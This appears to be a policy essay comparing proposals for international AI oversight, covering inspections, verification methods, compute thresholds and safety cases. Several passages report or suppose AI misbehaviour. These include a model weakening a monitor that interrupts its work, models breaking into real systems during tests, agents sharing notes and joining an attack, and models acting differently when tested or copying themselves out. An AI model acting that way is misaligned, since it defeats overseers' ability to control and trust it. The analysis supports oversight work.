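- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and give more countries access to it.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse.

Only the Governance Organization would make rules, and it would deal with accidents as well as misuse. Ho and colleagues think many of the same precautions help against both, such as assessing a model's risks before training, protecting its weights and monitoring it after release.

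The proposal describes three ways to check compliance, from the least intrusive to the most. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international organisation could examine whether each government has good rules and applies them. Or it could find and inspect large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. According to the proposal, the more intrusive methods would probably be harder to agree on.

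In a table that matches functions to goals, Ho and colleagues answer "yes" to safety standards as a way to make AI development safe, but only "maybe" to monitoring compliance or controlling inputs such as chips. They give monitoring and input controls a "yes" only for managing geopolitical risks, because competition may discourage states from regulating AI properly. On this account, reckless racing is the strongest reason to have inspectors. That seems right, because a government has less reason to cheat on a safety standard if it doesn't fear that a rival will gain by ignoring it.

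The Collaborative could use its AI to fix security holes or to study the threats that misused and misaligned systems might pose. But sharing its most powerful systems widely would also spread dangerous capabilities, so it might have to exclude states with hostile aims. The Safety Project would need access to companies' best models, which the companies might refuse for fear of theft. It could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build those models.

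Ho and colleagues don't give the Governance Organization the power to impose penalties itself. They suggest that other states could refuse to import AI from countries it hasn't certified, or allow access to AI and computing power only for countries that take part.

### Leaving inspections to national authorities

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, build a whole system on certification. Their International AI Organization would certify states, not companies. It would work like this:

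1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each state requires licences for the most capable models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest, as examples, covering models that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks whether the state's laws meet the standards and whether the state can enforce them.
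4. Certified states refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell them chips.

A company that broke the rules would face penalties at home and could lose its licence. A state that failed to supervise its companies would lose access to markets.

International penalties are often weak because each government would rather let others bear the cost of punishing violators. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest requiring states to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they can be certified. The restrictions would then apply unless a government acted to stop them. However, if a country with a large market left the scheme, others might drop their restrictions too.

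Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. If a country doesn't, the FAA can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. ICAO also helps countries that fall short. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, its staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to provide training. Such help suits a government that means well but lacks skill, as might be the case before a loss-of-control accident, while market bans suit one that defies the rules. A certifying body can use either, so it doesn't have to decide at the start whether a failure was deliberate.

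The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect agreement on military AI to come more slowly and hope civilian rules will be a useful trial. Their organisation would therefore deal with accidents and with misuse by private users, but not with a state that uses its own military AI to do harm.

National regulators would inspect companies, and the international organisation would assess the regulators, because international inspectors would probably pick up companies' technical secrets. Before July 2026, auditors assessing the United States might have asked whether any American regulator was checking how OpenAI monitored its agents during tests. If none was, the penalty would have been for other countries to stop buying American AI, which many would have found very hard.

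The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also relies on national authorities, but it would let them rule that a particular model is too dangerous. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose the treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, and developers could continue above it only if the institutes accepted that the model posed no unacceptable risk, "whether due to loss of control, other malfunction risks, or malicious use". Otherwise, the member states would have to make sure work on the model paused.

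Three kinds of inspection would support the treaty:

- The institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, with access to its inner workings.
- Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and the way it manages risk. They would also look at its safety culture, meaning whether staff really put safety first. The IAEA assesses this at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing employees.
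- Governments would search for undeclared computing through customs and financial records, remote monitoring and data on energy use. Inspectors could make routine visits, or "challenge" visits like those that chemical weapons inspectors can make when a state suspects cheating. An international institution might do this part to reduce suspicion between states.

The first two require the developer to cooperate, while the third could work even if the developer is hiding something. This proposal separates the two jobs more clearly than any other here, but it divides them by method rather than by danger, since the institutes would consider misuse and loss of control together.

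The treaty would ideally cover military models, and Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from it. The treaty's weak point is the pause, which states would have to enforce. The proposal sets out no penalty for a state that refuses to enforce it, and a government in a close race might well refuse. Other countries might also be unable to verify that state's test results, because each institute may get deep access only to models from its own country.

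### One scale for both dangers

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, sorts AI systems by the size of the risk they pose, whatever its cause. A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The paper lists nine possible protocols and proposes starting with one on public safety, which would cover both the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control. Military AI and the concentration of power might get their own protocols.

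The safety protocol would have four tiers:

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common international restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop or run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety measures exist |

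The proposed system would have five bodies. A scientific commission would estimate the risks, and a political council would decide how much risk to accept. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, a laboratory would do the joint work, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. After a breach, the agency would recommend a response and the council would decide whether to impose sanctions.

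A single scale is simple, but it can put very different systems under the same rule. Suppose one model could help terrorists make a virus, another might resist attempts to switch it off, and the commission rates both risks as tolerable. Moving both models into a secure laboratory would keep the first away from terrorists, which solves most of that problem, but the laboratory may not be able to control the second. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want the laboratory in order to stop companies or countries from cutting corners as they compete, a reason that applies to both models.

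The proposal describes two scenarios to show how much the protocol's work would depend on how AI develops. In one, AI improves slowly and researchers learn to control it. International rules would then mostly keep the best models safe from hackers and stop developers from openly releasing dangerous ones. In the other, AI improves quickly and nobody can control it reliably. Licensing would become much stricter, the authorities would try to keep chips from anyone outside the system, and even the joint laboratory would refrain from building the most powerful models it could.

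The protocol would thus address misuse if AI turned out to be controllable, and largely loss of control if it didn't. This is useful when governments disagree about which danger is greater, because they can sign without first settling the argument. But the commission would have to recognise whether AI was proving controllable. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that methods for assessing these risks are still at an early stage, and would have regulators rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates.

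*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) focuses on one danger, human extinction, and proposes a three-phase plan to address it for at least 20 years without one country imposing the solution on the rest. The first phase consists of measures meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence during those 20 years. In the second, "Stability", international institutions are meant to keep the controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or rogue development by governments and others. In the third, "Flourishing", scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to design AI that is safe and stays under human control.

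Fear of superintelligence motivates this plan, but it introduces international institutions partly to deal with people who might break the rules, and it leaves the science of control until last. Ho and colleagues' Safety Project, by contrast, could start its research immediately. The better order depends on how much time researchers have. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, it makes sense to stop it first.

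Most proposals that set a numerical limit apply it to computation, because inspectors can measure computation more easily than a model's capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues found limits ranging from 10²¹ operations, in a treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, in a plan by the campaign group PauseAI. Neither limit can separate a model that is dangerous only if misused from one that people could lose control of, since computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

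### The proposals compared

The table compares four of these schemes with a draft treaty that would halt work on more capable general-purpose AI, written by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The last column uses Maas and Villalobos's models.

| Proposal | Dangers | Main body | Whom inspectors check | After a breach | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Misuse and accidents | Governance Organization, alongside three other institutions | Governments, perhaps data centres | Other states might restrict trade or access | Scientific consensus, coordination, joint research, benefits |
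| Trager and colleagues | Misuse and accidents in civilian AI | International AI Organization | Governments; national regulators check companies | The state loses its certificate and market access | Coordination, enforcement |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Weapons and loss of control | Council and agency, with three other bodies | Governments, companies, AI facilities | The council may impose sanctions | Scientific consensus, enforcement, joint research |
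| Scholefield and colleagues | Malicious use, loss of control, other malfunctions | Network of national safety institutes | Models, developers, cloud providers | Member states pause the model | Enforcement |
| Scher and colleagues | Mainly loss of control of superintelligence | Technical body under a council led by the US and China | Chip clusters, researchers | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Enforcement |

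The treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses the narrowest danger and sets the harshest penalties. These choices are consistent, because a government that fears extinction may think it worth using force to prevent even one breach. The other four proposals rely on trade, sanctions or a pause, which might come too late to prevent an irreversible disaster.

Emergency response is almost missing from the published proposals. Ho and colleagues' list of eight functions doesn't include it, and it isn't the main job of any of the five bodies that Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe. Maas and Villalobos list only two proposals under emergency response, compared with more than a dozen under enforcement. They point to a neglected precedent, the IAEA's 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which requires a state to warn others if radiation could cross its border. States adopted it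 five months after the Chernobyl disaster.

### Requests to the Security Council

Interest in early warning also grew after the Hugging Face break-in. When Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, all four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua.

Bengio named concentration of power as a third threat, alongside misuse and loss of control. He wanted licensing, as well as international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

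Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to share information about new threats. He told the council that the most important decisions couldn't be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", Reuters reported. But standards are weaker than a licence, because a company can judge its own evidence unless someone else has the power to block the system.

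Amodei came closest to proposing inspections. He wanted a system that would let states assess the most capable AI and verify one another's commitments. He also wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common tests for both dangers, and an agreement that states would notify each other of incidents that matter for global security. Verifying commitments should ease a race, but assessing capabilities could reveal that two rivals are nearly equal, which increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

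Delangue wants more open-source AI, which he thinks would spread capabilities and control beyond a few companies and countries. This conflicts with several of the other proposals. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a protocol under which international rules would forbid developers to openly release any model that people could use to cause widespread harm. The two positions are compatible for weaker models, so the dispute is mainly about which models are too dangerous to release openly.

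In 2023 China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, and it has supported a UN-led process to set up an international institution, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues note. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. China presented it mainly as a way to cooperate on innovation, help developing countries benefit from AI and bring national rules closer together. The proposal therefore resembles Maas and Villalobos's models for coordinating regulation and sharing benefits more than their enforcement model.

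Such a body could still be useful for safety. Countries without leading AI companies have little reason to accept strict rules unless they get something in return. Ho et al. and Trager et al. would both use access to technology or markets as an incentive. But an organisation that only offered benefits would do little to restrain China or the United States, which already have the technology.

### Machinery made for catching violators

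Nobody has to break a rule for people to lose control of an AI system, so one might expect plans to prevent this to copy the regulators of aircraft or reactors. Many copy arms control or policing instead. Maas and Villalobos give several examples:

- Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a "global watchdog agency" that could track projects to build artificial general intelligence and halt unlawful ones.
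- Altman and two colleagues wanted an authority for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use.
- Gutierrez would send out alerts about dangerous AI modelled on Interpol's "red notices" for wanted people.
- Nindler would back a treaty on safe AI research with military force, in extreme cases, under the authority of the UN Security Council.

*A Narrow Path*, with its concern about rogue developers, and Scher and colleagues' treaty, with its search for hidden chips, fit the same pattern.

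There are clear exceptions. Trager and colleagues borrow mainly from aviation and shipping, but also from the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering by assessing governments' controls and leaves the pursuit of criminals to national police. According to Noema, the scientists at the Venice meeting on AI safety wanted a body to bring national safety authorities together and eventually audit their regulations. Scholefield and colleagues take their challenge inspections from chemical weapons control and their safety-culture audits from nuclear safety.

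The pattern is real, but loss of control may not explain it. The plans that borrow most from arms control tend to ban something or set a strict limit, and any limit gives someone a reason to evade it. Inspectors would have to find a hidden training run even if the developer sincerely believed its model was safe. This explanation is hard to test because most of the plans name several dangers and Maas and Villalobos's review dates from 2023.

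Copying the IAEA has other drawbacks. The agency opened in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, but it took a leading role in nonproliferation only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and gained much stronger verification powers only in 1997. An AI institution is unlikely to have 40 years to develop. One critic in the review, Stewart, doubts that inspectors can safeguard AI as they do nuclear material. He thinks the IAEA's advisory missions, which assess how well a country has prepared, are a better model.

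It is a mistake for a plan to borrow only from arms control. Inspectors who counted OpenAI's chips in June 2026 would probably have found nothing wrong. But auditors who interviewed its staff might have learned that in May one team had seen AI agents leaving each other notes, and that the people responsible for the software didn't know what this meant.

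## Who and what is inspected

An inspector who worries about misuse mostly wants to know where the dangerous things are and who can use them. There are five main things to check:

- Chip stocks: how many advanced AI chips exist, who bought them, and whether they are still where the owner says.
- Data centres: whether anyone is hiding one, and whether the known ones do the work their owners report.
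- Customers: who rents chips or pays for access to a model, and whether a customer is a front for somebody else.
- Model weights: who can copy them, and whether a spy could.
- Military and secret state projects, where a government is likeliest to misuse AI and least likely to let a foreigner in.

An inspector who worries about loss of control starts with developers that have every right to their chips and weights, and looks at what goes on inside:

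- Training runs: what methods the developer uses, and what new abilities a model gains along the way.
- Models in internal use, which may be more capable than anything the company sells.
- AI systems that do AI research: how much of the work they do, and what they can start without asking a person.
- Test environments: whether an agent inside one can reach the internet or other agents.
- Staff practice: whether anyone reads the alerts, and whether a warning reaches somebody who can stop the run.

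Inspectors who test only a company's public products will miss its internal models, which may be more capable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes charts that Anthropic published in December, which include unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has suggested some measures that outsiders could follow: the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic made the first measurements itself, but the outside evaluators it has promised to admit would also monitor such figures.

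### How inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspectors' task into four checks:

1. The developer's models and their outputs really came from the code and data it declared.
2. Those models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as a low enough score on a test of dangerous abilities.
3. The declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres.
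4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

A cheat would choose the easiest check to beat, so an inspection scheme is only about as good as its weakest check. Inspectors concerned with misuse by states would care most about hidden data centres, while those concerned with loss of control would care more about the properties of declared models.

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle contribute to all four checks.

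| Method | What it can see | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data that each chip handles | Tampering by a chip's maker or a skilled state | Some features exist, but this use of them poses unsolved problems |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Traffic on a connection that nobody tapped | Engineers are building pilots; the strongest versions need new hardware |
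| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | Small jobs within the margin of error | Needs new sensors, secure computers and more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know, including secret sites | Projects with a few loyal staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Good liars, and problems that nobody noticed | Could start soon |
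| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and secret plans | Much of what computers do inside a data centre | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Inspectors would compare the sensor readings with the developer's own records. A power meter gives an estimate of how much computing a data centre has done. The developer declares the jobs it ran, and inspectors rerun random pieces of them on a small, secure set of chips to check whether the results match. If the declared jobs are genuine but add up to much less computing than the estimate, the data centre has also done computing that the developer didn't declare.

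*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, expresses more confidence in devices outside the chips than in new features inside them. Inspectors can't examine the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it, so a country that distrusted the manufacturer couldn't trust the chip either. New chip features would also take several years to spread. Simpler devices attached to the network might take only months of focused work, and rival countries could build them together.

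The devices would still have to convince a rival without giving it the model. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which the countries would build and guard jointly, and a technique from cryptography called a commitment. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from some data. It doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can confirm that they match. An inspection would go roughly like this:

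1. As a developer trains or runs a model, its chips or the network devices produce commitments to the code, data and weights involved.
2. The developer later sends the real files, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, so the developer can't substitute a safer model.
4. They run the inspectors' tests, and only the results come out.

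The inspectors could also keep some tests secret, making it harder for a developer to train a model just to pass them. The main difficulty would be securing the building and its computers against several of the world's best intelligence services at once.

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that countries couldn't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They were less sure that systems for detecting AI emergencies would be verifiable by then. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected verification to remain limited after five years, because armed forces won't let rivals examine how their weapons work. That is a problem for an agency built to stop states from misusing AI, since military projects may be what it most needs to inspect.

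Engineers have since begun testing parts of this on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the computations. A startup, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its results, including failures. Having people try to cheat the equipment is the right kind of test, though a rack is far smaller than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

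AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China station inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies without waiting for the equipment. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and computer records, but not change them. They could also question staff and use AI agents to search the records for possible violations. Much of this material already exists because many companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could enforce detailed limits, such as how long an agent may work unsupervised or whether it may start a training run.

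One objection is that the inspectors would learn trade secrets. The proposal's reply is that both countries can steal most of these anyway. That seems inadequate, because theft may be slow or incomplete, while inspectors would be shown around the companies. Inspectors in known companies also couldn't see a secret project elsewhere, so the proposal includes a check on chip supply. Chipmakers would hand over production and sales records, and inspectors would compare these with the chips that companies declare. They would also check the declarations against satellite images and electricity data.

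One advantage of the proposal over sensors and taps is that people can ask about other people. A network tap records what an agent sent, but not whether anyone on duty understood it. Baker and colleagues mostly leave a company's general cybersecurity out of their scheme, but they think whistleblowers would be well placed to reveal whether staff follow security rules that affect their daily work.

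### One data centre, inspected twice

Suppose an American company has 50,000 AI chips in one data centre. It rents some to customers, runs its public models on others, and uses the rest to train and test new models. Two teams of inspectors visit, one looking for misuse and the other for signs that the company could lose control of a system.

| | Misuse inspectors | Loss-of-control inspectors |
|---|---|---|
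| What they ask for | Chip purchase records and serial numbers, power readings, the customer list, and a log of everyone who has opened the weights | Logs of large jobs, a list of unreleased models and their uses, each agent's permissions, plans of the test environments, and past alerts |
| Whom they interview | Purchasing managers, sales staff, security guards and the head of security | Engineers on night duty, researchers who run the tests, and staff who raised concerns or left |
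| What they try | Finding a random sample of chips, and getting at the weights without permission | Getting out of a test environment, and stopping an agent without warning its operators first |
| When they leave satisfied | They can account for every chip and customer, the declared work explains the power use, and nobody has unexplained access to the weights | Their escape attempts fail and set off an alarm, someone on duty stops the agent within minutes, and staff accounts of past incidents match the logs |

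Both teams might question the same entry in the company's logs, for a job labelled "security evaluation" that used 2,000 chips for three days. The misuse inspectors want to know who ordered it and whether it was really a test, since the label could hide an attack on a foreign network. They move on once they have seen the order and matched the job to the power readings. The loss-of-control inspectors accept that it was a test and ask which safeguards the company had switched off, what the AI agents could access, and who was monitoring them on the second night.

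A customer could also pass the loss-of-control inspection but fail the misuse inspection. For example, a customer that is a front for a weapons programme might use an obedient, well-isolated model to design a pathogen. If its staff watch the model closely and can stop it at any moment, the loss-of-control inspectors might consider its controls a good example for the other customers.

Good records would help both teams. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check whether companies have slowed down. Each company would log every job with its chip time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and data, and name any AI agent that started the job. The company would estimate how much of its computing went into making models more capable, and might publish the estimate every two weeks. An outside auditor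 would check the estimate.

The misuse inspectors could use this log to look for missing computing time, while the loss-of-control inspectors could see the amount of research that agents were starting by themselves. But a company under pressure might rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of the log, or describe capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their plan isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

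### The compute threshold

Inspectors can't visit every computer, so both designs need a rule for deciding where to look. Most proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a duty applies. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and a more capable model would be more useful to a terrorist and could be harder to control. A developer can estimate the computation before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

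However, computation has become a much worse guide to capability. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. According to 机器之心, his colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of the models had taken far fewer operations, and the count includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training.

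California's AI safety law, SB 53, as passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not meet that definition. The company would still have duties under the law if it had trained even one larger model, but a rule that applied to each model separately would have excluded much of what it released.

A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but it could also affect smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his warning that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden them. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations used for leading models. Anthropic's statement, published four days after his remarks, puts most of the year's Claude models below 10²⁶ operations, and possibly below 10²⁵. A threshold high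 enough to exempt smaller developers might therefore also exempt some of the best models. Governments could instead reduce the burden by setting a low threshold and asking for only a short test from developers whose models turn out to be weak.

Kaplan's statement also affects the search for hidden projects. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, 10²⁶ operations would take about 13,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months. Those chips would cost around $400 million at 2025 prices, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. But if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, after two years the same capability would need only about 1,400 chips for three months. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for thousands of chips running for months. Harack and colleagues assumed from the start that algorithms might improve rapidly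 and that developers could spread training over many small sites, and the first assumption now looks prudent.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post written the next day, called the news bad for most proposed agreements that rely on checking computation. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. A commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having taken more than 10²⁶ operations. If only those models have the most dangerous abilities, inspectors have more time than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic hasn't given figures for individual models, so outsiders can't tell whether its strongest ones passed 10²⁶.

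Governments could instead limit something closer to capability. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to train models below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't capture skills that models learn through reinforcement learning, such as writing code.

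Kaplan's own data show that loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. These comparisons are within one company, so they avoid the problem that companies measure loss on different data. Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss alone would push developers into more reinforcement learning, which could make alignment worse.

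Anthropic would rather combine measures of a finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors, and the share of AI research that AI does. These track the danger more directly, but a model can't be tested until it has been built. A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which companies to inspect first, provided that companies below it can't assume they are safe from inspection.

The threshold for inspection will need to keep falling under either design. An agency focused on misuse can tie it to a known ability, such as helping someone make a virus, and lower it as systems with that ability take fewer resources to build. An agency focused on loss of control has no such reference point, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people can no longer stop it.

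### Stolen weights and permitted models

Suppose five people steal the weights of a licensed model and run it to plan attacks. They don't train anything, so they never cross a training threshold, and they need far fewer chips than the developer did. Loss-of-control inspectors could be examining the developer's test environments while the thieves run the model elsewhere. Misuse inspectors would have tried to prevent the theft, but once it has happened, they won't find the thieves by counting chips in large data centres.

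Most of the six methods fail here too. Baker and colleagues point out that so few people need to be involved that there may be nobody to inform on them, and that power meters can't pick out such a small job. Chip features or network taps might help if, before the theft, the developer had encrypted the weights so that only monitored chips could unlock them. Searching for the thieves afterwards could mean monitoring ordinary computers, since the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their scheme, partly to limit government intrusion. An agency would therefore do better to spend its money on guarding weights and leave the hunt for stolen copies to the police and intelligence services.

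An agency designed to detect misuse could miss a permitted model that behaves dangerously inside its own company. Suppose the company has declared every chip and secured the weights, and only its own researchers use the model. They ask it to improve the software for training its successor, and it also weakens a monitor that keeps interrupting its work. Inspectors would find no smuggler, thief or suspicious customer, and the power readings would match the declared job because the model weakened the monitor during that job.

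Inspectors would have a chance of catching it if they could read the records of what agents changed, and if the company required a person to approve any change to a monitor. In August, OpenAI itself asked California for stricter rules under SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

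## What counts as evidence: compliance and safety

Compliance evidence shows whether a party did, or is doing, some defined thing, while safety evidence has to support a prediction that a system won't cause serious harm where it will run, including in conditions nobody has tried yet. For example, good records can show whether a company had a person approve every change to its monitors, but they can't show in the same way whether its next model would try to weaken one.

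Most inspection plans deal with compliance. Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. A "Prover" tries to show that it is keeping the rules, and a "Verifier" looks for signs that the Prover is breaking them. This works because the agreement defines what counts as a breach, which a treaty that simply banned unsafe AI would not do.

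In the summer of 2026, Anthropic set out to answer a narrow question, whether its models had broken into real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company hurried its first search to disclose any incidents soon, and missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, including the fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

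That answer could still be wrong, because Claude was reviewing other versions of Claude, and the assessment left out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests. But old transcripts don't change while people search them, so more effort should bring the answer closer to the truth. Anthropic would still have to guess how its next model will behave, even after a perfect search.

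### Checking chips and testing models

Suppose a company has 50,000 AI chips and secretly uses 1% of them for something an agreement forbids. An inspector picks 300 at random. Each has a 99% chance of not being misused, so the chance that the sample contains no misused chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total number of chips hardly matters, and a sample of 300 would work about as well if the company had five million.

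Smaller breaches are harder to find. If the company misuses only 0.1% of its chips, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including a misused chip, and the inspector would need to sample about 3,000 to get back to 95%. An agency can decide in advance the smallest breach it wants to detect and choose the sample size to match.

The calculation assumes that the company has listed all its chips, that inspectors choose the sample, and that they can recognise a misused chip. The last assumption is doubtful, since a chip looks the same whatever it computes. If inspectors recognised a misused chip only half the time, their chance of finding one would fall from 95% to 78%. Checking 600 chips would bring it back to 95%.

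Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 3,000 tasks and the agent never does anything harmful. If its true failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, which is again about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be even smaller. Statisticians call one in a thousand the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, they can approximate this bound by dividing three by the number of tests.

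| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

A failure rate of one in a thousand is tolerable if failure means a badly formatted spreadsheet, but not if it means an attack on a hospital. Showing that failures are rarer than that takes more tests, but large developers can run millions of automated ones. The main obstacle is that test results put a limit on the failure rate in real use only if the tests resemble real use and the system doesn't behave differently when tested.

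Tests of AI agents can fail to resemble real use, partly because agents can influence each other. The formula treats each test as a separate trial, but in July OpenAI's agents were sharing a message board, and most of those using it joined the attack. Thousands of clean tests of agents working alone would have provided little evidence about that situation. Developers can make their tests more realistic once they know what is missing, but OpenAI's response team didn't know that the message board existed.

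An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently in response. Inspectors counting chips don't have this problem, because a chip can't react to an inspection. The chips' owner can still cheat by hiding chips or forging records, but inspectors expect that and can choose their sample without warning.

People have designed other machines to behave differently during tests. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, where some cars produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Because the deception was deliberate, investigators could look for the code and the people who approved it. Training could make an AI model behave similarly without anyone intending it, and no one can yet check for this by reading the model's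 weights. Testers can watch the model in real use, as the researchers did with the cars, but a failure there might cause the disaster they wanted to prevent.

### Building a safety case

Developers combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They specify the system, where it will run and which harms matter. They then break the overall claim into smaller claims, give the evidence for each, and say what could make the argument wrong. Reviewers look for gaps, for example by writing the best opposing case they can.

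Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a large example, covering the company's models up to mid-July. Its section on misalignment considers whether a model could use its access inside an organisation to cause a catastrophe later, such as by tampering with safety research or copying itself to outside computers. The argument consists of eight claims, which amount to the following:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at hiding misbehaviour from Anthropic's checks.
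2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about will probably do little harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations will probably do little harm.
5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations.
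6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment of the general kind.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that somebody has made a model misaligned on purpose is low.

The last claim is about misuse, since even a developer worried about its own mistakes has to consider sabotage by a spy or an employee.

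An argument of this kind can be stronger than any of its parts, because a catastrophe would require a model to have a dangerous tendency, escape detection and then succeed. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attempt in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one attempt in a thousand. But if whatever gets past one also gets past the others, all three will still miss one in ten.

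Much of Anthropic's argument therefore depends on the claim that its models can't hide misbehaviour well. If that is wrong, a good record in tests means less, and monitoring is less likely to catch a bad model. The company lists better-hidden abilities among the argument's limitations, along with sudden changes as models grow and the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

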